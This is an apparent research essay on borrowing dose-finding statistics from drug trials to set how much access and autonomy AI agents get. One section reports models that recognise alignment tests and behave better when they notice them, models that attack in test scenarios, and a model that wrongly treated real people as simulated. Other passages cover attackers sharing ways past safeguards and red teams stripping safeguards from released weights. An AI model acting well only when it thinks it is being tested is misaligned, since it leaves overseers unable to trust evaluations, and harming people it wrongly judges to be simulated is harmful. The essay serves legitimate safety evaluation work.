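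Attackers learn from one another, too. If one user in 10,000 can work out how to get past a safeguard, a test with 500 users has a 95% chance of missing the method. With 10,000 users there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. That person may then publish the method, which would raise the harm rate across all users.

This gives a good reason to expect more harm as access widens. It also makes access different from a drug dose. Investigators can give a high dose to a single patient, but a developer cannot give public access to a single attempt, because the risk depends on how many other people have access. A small test can only imitate public access, for example by having a red team pool its discoveries over several weeks and counting the whole exercise as one trial. This makes the attempts more realistic but the sample much smaller.

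Dose-finding methods can account for users who differ only in skill. O'Quigley and Conaway describe a trial with two groups of patients, one of which may tolerate less of the drug. The statistician fits one version of the model in which the groups have the same risk at every dose, and another in which the more sensitive group has the risk that the other group would have one dose higher. The statistician then uses the results to judge which version is more plausible. A red team could apply this method to ordinary users and expert attackers and recommend a different deployment level for each, although small samples would often not show which version is more plausible.

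Developers also repair the system they are testing. After a harm event, a company will want to retrain the model or add a filter before continuing, whereas an investigator cannot alter the drug halfway through a trial. The old results then describe a system that no longer exists. The strictest approach would be to start again after every change, but testers could run fewer new tests if they kept the old results as pseudo-data with less weight than new ones, much as O'Quigley and Conaway use imaginary attempts to express a prior. Testers would have to judge how much weight to give the old results, since a repair can also create new faults.

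Reducing oversight in stages has another weakness, because the physicians or engineers who limit the harm also detect it. In the last stage of the Utah pilot, physicians see only a sample of prescriptions. If one prescription in a hundred were a mistake and they reviewed a tenth of them, they would find about one mistake per 1,000 prescriptions. The system could then look ten times safer than in the earlier stages. Dividing the mistakes found by the number of prescriptions reviewed corrects this, as long as the sample is random and the reviewers are equally alert at every stage.

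### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a patient can't suppress a toxic reaction when a doctor is watching. In the UK AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, were much more aware that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

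Tests can also overstate harm, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on a real network. In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

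Errors of this kind would matter less if they were the same at every level, but they could be much worse if more capable or more autonomous systems recognise tests more often. The following invented case has three levels, and the model always behaves well when it recognises the test.

| Level | True harm rate | Attempts in which the model recognises the test | Harm rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
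| 1 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 2% |

With a target of 10%, the method should choose level 2. Suppose the power model has every advantage, with a skeleton equal to the true rates. The results at level 1 lead the method to level 2, where harm is observed in 5% of attempts. After enough attempts, the model estimates a rate of about 12% for level 3, which is closer to the target than 5%, so the method moves up. At level 3, harm is observed in 2% of attempts and the method stays there, although the true rate is twice the target. More data would only strengthen that choice.

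Keeping the model fixed also helps here, since the same model is likely to be about equally good at detecting tests at each permission level. But a test on "live systems" is harder to stage convincingly than one in which the agent only reads code, so the model may recognise it as a test. Testers can record how often the model mentions a test and compare runs with and without such remarks, but a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour. They can also draw their tasks from real use, as Williams and colleagues did with OpenAI's conversations.

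Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. That is sensible for a safety decision, particularly as Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated in July. It means counting the harm event and accepting that the measured rate may be too high. Good behaviour by a model that has recognised the test deserves less trust, and a strict scoring rule could leave those runs out of the denominator. In the invented case, this would restore the true rates, because the model misbehaves at its usual rate whenever it does not notice the test. But the sample would be smaller, with only 10 of every 100 attempts counting at level 3.

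### Can a step be reversed?

The CRM lowers the level when the estimated risk becomes too high, so it depends on being able to return to a lower one. In a drug trial, the next patient gets a smaller dose, although the patient who had the toxicity may not recover. Restricted access to an AI system works in much the same way, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw a permission, close accounts or require human approval again within hours.

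Returning to an earlier stage may be slower when several parties share control. Utah's agreement lasts only a year, which limits how long a mistake can last, but every party must sign any change to the protocol that the agreement does not already provide for. Commercial pressure can also slow a return, since customers who have built their work around an autonomous agent will resist its removal. The simplest remedy is to agree on the conditions for moving down before the first step up, as trial investigators do with stopping rules.

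Releasing a model's weights is different because the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone can copy the weights, run them without the developer's safeguards and train the model further. If a model has a million uses a day, a fault that causes harm once in 100,000 uses would cause 10 harms a day. If the developer controls access and withdraws the model after a week, the total is 70. If the weights are public and use continues at the same rate, the total is 3,650 after a year, even if the developer discovers the fault on the first day.

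Open release therefore should not be the top level of a CRM trial. The trial tests a level to gather data on it, and sometimes goes too high before coming back down. Its final choice can also be too high, as it often was in the simulations by James and colleagues. A later phase of drug testing can still correct that error, but nothing could correct it once a model's weights were public.

A developer can still learn something about open release beforehand by giving a red team the weights in a closed environment and letting it remove the safeguards and retrain the model. Every step of this test is reversible as long as the weights stay in that environment. However, the test shows what a skilled team can do with current tools, while people who download the weights will have years to work on the model, with better tools.

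## Can a dose-finding design aim at rare harms, and what could replace it?

The CRM is designed to find the level whose harm rate is closest to the target, even if that rate is above the target. If the target is 20% and two neighbouring levels have harm rates of 5% and 34%, the correct choice under this rule is the 34% level, because it is 14 percentage points from the target and the 5% level is 15 points away. Doctors accept targets of 20% to 33% in cancer trials because they expect stronger doses to bring more benefit as well as more harm.

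A coding agent's usefulness does not depend in the same way on its doing harm. An agent that never deletes the wrong file is better than one that sometimes does. But the CRM favors the level whose harm rate is closest to the target, so it prefers any level with a positive harm rate below twice the target to a harmless one. With a target of 1%, it would choose a level with a rate of 1.9% over one with a rate of zero. A developer would usually want the highest level whose harm rate stays below a limit instead.

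Someone still has to choose the target harm rate. One way is to compare the time a higher level saves with the time lost to a harm event. If letting the agent work without approval saves two minutes per session, and undoing an unwanted change takes 20 minutes, the developer breaks even when 10% of sessions cause harm. If a harm event loses 1,000 hours of work, the break-even rate is one in 30,000. This calculation works only if the same people receive the benefit and bear the harm, as a cancer patient does. A stranger whose server an agent damages gets none of the saved time.

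### Penalising overdoses

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC) in 1998 to make overshooting less likely. It is a Bayesian design in which the MTD is the exact dose at which risk reaches the target. After each result, the method calculates a probability distribution for the MTD and chooses the dose that has only a probability α of exceeding it. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, gives the loss that this rule minimises. If the MTD is ξ and the patient receives dose *d*, the loss is

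α(ξ − *d*) if the dose is too low, and (1 − α)(*d* − ξ) if it is too high.

With α at 0.25, which Oron and Hoff describe as a common choice, an overdose is penalized three times as heavily as an equally large underdose.

EWOC causes few DLTs, but it often settles on too low a dose. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*, tried to keep the caution without losing accuracy. They replaced the CRM's distance from the target θ with

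(*p* − θ)² / [*p*ᶜ(1 − *p*)²⁻ᶜ],

where *p* is the harm rate at a level and a smaller *c* penalises overdoses more. Suppose the target is 30% and two doses have estimated rates of 20% and 40%. The ordinary rule cannot choose between them. With *c* at 0.5, the penalties are 0.031 for the lower dose and 0.034 for the higher one, so the next patient receives the lower dose.

In simulated trials with 30 patients, six doses and a target DLT rate of 25%, the most cautious version (*c* = 0.3) reduced the share of patients with DLTs by two to three percentage points, or nearly one patient per trial. It chose the right dose about as often as the ordinary CRM, and somewhat more often when the right dose was among the lowest.

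Mozgunov and Jaki also replayed a breast cancer trial of the drug everolimus. With the ordinary CRM, the trial treated 21 patients, ten of whom had DLTs, before stopping for toxicity. With the new rule, it reached the same conclusion after nine patients and four DLTs. But the replay started with three patients at the lowest dose who had no DLTs. In the real trial, three of the six patients at that dose had one. Only one in 20 orderings of those six patients starts with the three who had no DLT, and the two rules led to the same choices after any other start.

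The modified rule is less useful to an AI developer than these results suggest, because it chooses only the doses given during the trial. Mozgunov and Jaki still use the ordinary distance to choose the final dose. In the four scenarios where the MTD was neither the lowest nor the highest dose, the final choice was too high in 21% to 29% of trials with the ordinary CRM and in 22% to 28% with the modified rule. In an AI test, the final choice is the level that users would get. A developer could apply the penalty to that choice too, but would then choose too low a level more often.

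### When no harm appears

Overdose control still needs harm events to learn from. The table shows how often 60 independent attempts would produce none.

| True harm rate | Chance of no harm in 60 attempts | Average attempts until the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.000003% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 10 |
| 1% | 55% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 10,000 |

The likelihood version of the CRM does not use its model until a harm event occurs. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 94% of 60-attempt tests would therefore end in the first stage. If that stage moves up a level after every three attempts without harm, a test with four levels reaches the top after nine attempts and spends the other 51 there. The developer has then followed a rule that can only raise the level, and has no estimate at the end.

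The Bayesian version can start without a harm event, but the prior then determines most of its decisions. Suppose the target is 1%, the skeleton for four levels is 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, and the power *a* has the exponential prior with a mean of 1. The test starts at level 1 and may not skip levels. The original CRM estimates the harm rate at each level by putting the average value of *a* into the curve. One attempt without harm at level 1 raises that average from 1 to 1.13, and another at level 2 raises it to 1.21. Level 4 now has the estimate closest to 1%, but the test must try level 3 first. If that attempt also causes no harm, the test moves to level 4. If the true harm rate were 10% at every level, ten times the target, the test would still reach level 4 after three attempts 73% of the time.

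Other versions average the harm rate itself instead of *a*. Mozgunov and Jaki cite a finding that this makes no noticeable difference in a one-parameter model, but the difference is noticeable at a target of 1%. The prior gives some probability to values of *a* near zero, where every harm rate is close to 100%. This raises the average harm rate at level 1 to 13% before any testing, although the skeleton value is 0.1%, and the test needs 19 clean attempts to leave that level.

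Overdose control can use the same curve and prior. It allows a level only if the probability that the level's harm rate exceeds 1% is at most α. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Prior mean of *a* | Clean attempts at level 1 before moving to level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CRM, averaging *a* | 1 | 1 |
| CRM, averaging the harm rate | 1 | 19 |
| Overdose control, α = 0.25 | 1 | 22 |
| Overdose control, α = 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
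| Overdose control, α = 0.05 | 1 | about 190 |

Overdose control gives the developer a useful setting, because a smaller α makes the test much more cautious. But doubling the prior mean cuts the number of clean attempts required from 22 to three, and the developer could not tell from a clean series which prior was better.

### Low targets in medicine

Some medical trials set toxicity targets below the usual range for cancer trials. *Adjusting perioperative methadone dose for elderly and fragile hip fracture patients (MetaHip-trial)* (Pedersen, Nygaard and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned CRM trial with a target of 10%. The patients are at least 60 years old and receive one dose of methadone, an opioid painkiller, during surgery for a broken hip. The harm is respiratory depression, or dangerously weak breathing, within 24 hours.

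The trial has three doses with a skeleton of 5%, 10% and 20%, and uses the same exponential prior as the example above. It enrolls at most 40 patients. Once it has more than ten, it can stop early if there is a 95% probability that the toxicity rate at even the lowest dose exceeds the threshold. It can also stop if the 95% credible interval for the toxicity rate at the chosen dose lies between 0% and 10%.

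Pedersen and colleagues took the figure of 40 patients from a sample-size formula by Cheung, using a target of 10%, an accuracy of 0.6 and an odds ratio of 2. They therefore accepted a 60% chance of choosing the right dose if the odds of harm double from each dose to the next. The doses just below, at and just above the target would then have harm rates of about 5%, 10% and 18%.

Lower targets require more attempts. One attempt at a level with harm rate *p* provides information about the log-odds of harm in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). By this rough calculation, a test would need about 360 attempts at a rate of 1%, or 3,600 at 0.1%, to learn as much as 40 patients provide at 10%. These numbers are scaled from the hip-fracture figure, not calculated with Cheung's formula, but they show that a low target is feasible for an automated test.

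In all three cases, however, the test would cause the harm about four times on average. A developer can therefore use the CRM for a rare harm only if causing that harm several times is acceptable. It may be acceptable in a sealed copy of a computer system, but not when the harm is an attack on a hospital.

### A harm that would suit the method

A dose-finding design best suits harms that are frequent enough to appear in a short test and minor enough that a developer can reasonably tolerate some of them. Testers should also be able to detect the harms before the next attempt and undo them afterwards. Anaesthetists have used the CRM for an outcome of this kind. Oron and Hoff describe an experiment by Dougherty and colleagues in which the unwanted event was pain and the target rate was 20%. Of the 25 patients, 18 received the second of four dose levels, and three of those 18 felt pain.

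An AI counterpart is a coding agent that changes something its task did not authorise. Suppose a developer tests the agent on a copy of a project, with technical limits on what it can write to:

- **Level 1:** one file named in the task
- **Level 2:** any file in the same folder
- **Level 3:** any file in the project
- **Level 4:** the project and its configuration settings

After each session, a script compares the agent's changes with a list of authorised ones and restores the original files. The target is the 10% break-even rate calculated earlier. The developer runs sessions in groups of ten and moves up after each clean group until the first harm event.

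| Level | Skeleton | Harm events | Fitted rate after 30 sessions | Fitted rate after 60 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 of 10 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0 of 10 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 2 of 10, then 5 of 40 | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 20% | not tested | 20.4% | 20.2% |

The first group at level 3 has two harm events, which lets the developer fit the power model. The estimate for level 3 is 10.3%, so the test stays there. Three more groups with one harm event each hardly change the estimate, and after 60 sessions the CRM recommends level 3.

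This is a sensible use of the method, since the developer gets a recommendation from 60 sessions and every harm event was reversible. But if 10% were a firm ceiling, level 3 would not pass, because its 40 sessions give an upper bound of 24.5%. Levels 1 and 2 would not pass either, because ten sessions without a harm event give an upper bound of 26%.

The developer should also record what kind of change the agent made, because a stray comment and an overwritten password file both count as one harm event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study this problem in a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car must intervene. Their example has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log lists only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many dangers the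 monitor missed. They find that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

### Testing one level until the evidence is strong enough

For rarer harms, a developer can test each level separately instead of fitting a curve. The simplest method is the up-and-down design described earlier, with a much longer run of clean attempts required before each step up. To stay near a harm rate of 1%, the design would need a run of 69, since a level with that rate has an even chance of producing 69 clean attempts in a row. At 0.1%, it would need 693. Because this design keeps testing near the target rate, it keeps causing harm, which a test that ends in approval or rejection avoids.

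The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares an acceptable harm rate *p*₀ with an unacceptable one *p*₁. After *n* attempts with *k* harm events, the tester calculates

Λ = *k* log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *k*) log[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)].

Let α now be the tolerated chance of rejecting an acceptable system and β the tolerated chance of approving an unacceptable one. The tester approves the level when Λ falls to log[β/(1 − α)], rejects it when Λ rises to log[(1 − β)/α], and otherwise continues testing.

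Suppose a harm rate of 0.1% is acceptable, 1% is unacceptable, and both error chances are 5%. Each clean attempt lowers the log-likelihood ratio Λ by 0.009, and each harm event raises it by 2.3. The tester can approve the level when Λ reaches −2.94 and rejects it when Λ reaches 2.94. With no harm events, approval takes 326 clean attempts. One harm event raises the requirement to 580 clean attempts, and two within the first 185 attempts lead to rejection.

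A fixed test that requires 299 clean attempts is slightly shorter, but it would reject a system with a harm rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time. The sequential test would reject that system only about 5% of the time because a system can still pass after one harmful result.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to the reliability of AI agents. In its example, an agent should pass 90% of its trials, and a pass rate of 80% would be a failure. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. With the paper's error limits, the sequential test could approve an agent after 20 consecutive passes.

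A developer could run such a test at each level and stop at the first level the system fails. The chance of approving any unacceptable level would still be only about 5%, however many levels there were, because the system would have to wrongly pass the test at the first unacceptable level it reached. This holds even if the levels are in the wrong order of risk.

Wald's calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the harm rate is constant. It gives no specific guarantee for harm rates between the two chosen ones, so a system with a harm rate of 0.5% might pass or fail.

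A developer could use a related test to decide when to move back down after deployment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a likelihood-ratio test that compares a reference harm rate with an evenly weighted range of higher rates. Its limit on false alarms holds as long as the chance of harm on each attempt, given everything that happened before, is no higher than the reference rate, so the attempts need not be independent. A small increase could take a long time to detect, so the lack of an alarm does not show that the level is safe.

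### Bounds that allow repeated checking

The exact upper bound is valid only for a number of attempts chosen beforehand, so a developer cannot keep recalculating it and stop once it is low enough. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, and a team plans to approve the system after 299 attempts with no harm events or, failing that, after 473 attempts with at most one. Under either rule alone, the team would approve the system about 5% of the time. Using both, it would do so 7.6% of the time, and every further check would raise that chance.

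A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the developer can stop at any time. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) traces the idea to Hoeffding, Darling and Robbins, and Lai. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops a newer method, which uses imaginary bets to construct the sequence.

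To test whether the harm rate could be *u* or higher, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction λ on each attempt being clean. A clean attempt multiplies the money by 1 + λ*u*, and a harm event multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − *u*). If the harm rate is *u* or higher, the bets are fair at best, so the tester's expected money never exceeds one unit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. If the money reaches 20 units, the tester can rule out a harm rate of *u* or higher with 95% confidence.

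If the tester spreads the first unit evenly over all values of λ between 0 and 1, *n* clean attempts turn it into

[(1 + *u*)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1] / [*u*(*n* + 1)].

The upper bound is the value of *u* at which this equals 20.

| Clean attempts | Bound for a fixed number of attempts | Bound valid at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

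The freedom to check at any time therefore raises the bound by about half, so getting it below 1% takes 454 clean attempts instead of 299. The attempts need not be independent if the claim is about the chance of harm on each attempt given the previous results. But to apply the bound to deployment, the developer must assume that this chance will be the same there.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach for developers who repair each fault they find. It bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not seen before. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If four kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.4%.

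The probability of a new kind of failure falls as testing reveals more kinds. Li and colleagues therefore combine bets that start at different times, so that an early run of discoveries does not count against the system forever. A developer can stop testing when the upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure falls below a chosen limit, with a stated probability that the true value is also below that limit. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than even a Good–Turing bound that allows only one check.

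The basic method assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the tasks in deployment, although an extension can correct for a known difference between the two. A low bound also does not cover failures of a known kind, so a developer who has seen the agent delete a database once must still fix that fault or plan for it.

### Expanding on the basis of past safe operation

A third approach uses past safe operation to decide how much further operation to allow. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops it for self-driving vehicles. These vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. A Bayesian calculation lowers this to 69 million, but only for someone who is already 90% confident that the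 vehicles are 100 times safer than the target.

Bishop and colleagues therefore set a weaker target, the probability that a fleet will have no accident during a limited further period. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few features of the prior and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that this caution is needed because, with few or no failures, common default priors add unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic.

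In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Suppose it has operated without an accident, and the planned future operation is *k* times as long as the past. In the least favourable case, the probability of no accident in that period is the smallest value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

for any *x* between 0 and 1, where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past operation safely. If *P* is 0.9 and *k* is 5, the result is 94%. Bishop and colleagues give the values of *P* that an assessor needs for different goals:

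| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | *P* for 90% confidence | *P* for 95% confidence | *P* for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A developer needs much less prior confidence to extend a deployment in small steps than in large ones. If an agent has completed 10,000 sessions without harm, a developer who initially gave it an 82% chance of having no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that the next 10,000 will also be harmless. For the same confidence about only the next 2,000 sessions, an initial 50% chance is enough.

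Growth shortens the period that this confidence covers. If *k* is 5 and the number of vehicles stays constant, one safe year supports five more. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, it supports only about 1.45 more years, because the larger fleet reaches the same total operation sooner. AI products can grow faster. If use doubles every month, next month's use will be about as large as all past use combined, so a developer would need the values in the *k* = 1 row just to cover that month.

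The result depends heavily on the belief that the system may have no faults. With a uniform prior on the harm rate, which gives no special weight to zero, 10,000 clean sessions would give only about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 are all clean. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial probability of zero faults is plausible for simple safety systems, but not for the complex machine learning that drives a car on public roads. For an AI agent, the assumption might suit a small program that blocks access to certain files, but it would be hard to defend for the language model itself.

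For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence that the failure rate is below some very small value. This is easier to justify, but the prediction can never be better than that value implies, however long the system runs safely. Both versions require the system and its use to stay the same, and one accident undermines the whole argument.

Each 95% figure also covers only one period. Over unlimited operation, a developer who starts with *P* at 0.82 accepts up to an 18% chance of an eventual accident. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that some uncertainty at launch may be tolerable if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. This argument is easier to accept for harms that a developer can contain and repair.

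A safe record can become less convincing as it grows longer if the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that conservative confidence first rises with failure-free testing, then peaks and falls towards zero. A plausible reason is that tests that keep repeating the same easy conditions would also produce a very long clean record.

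Evidence gathered before conditions change can still be useful afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

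A developer could use the same reasoning after repairing an agent, if it had good reason to think the repair had not made the agent more dangerous. The reasoning does not apply to a step up in access or autonomy, because the developer expects the higher level to be riskier. A clean record at level 2 may justify more use at that level, but moving to level 3 requires separate evidence.
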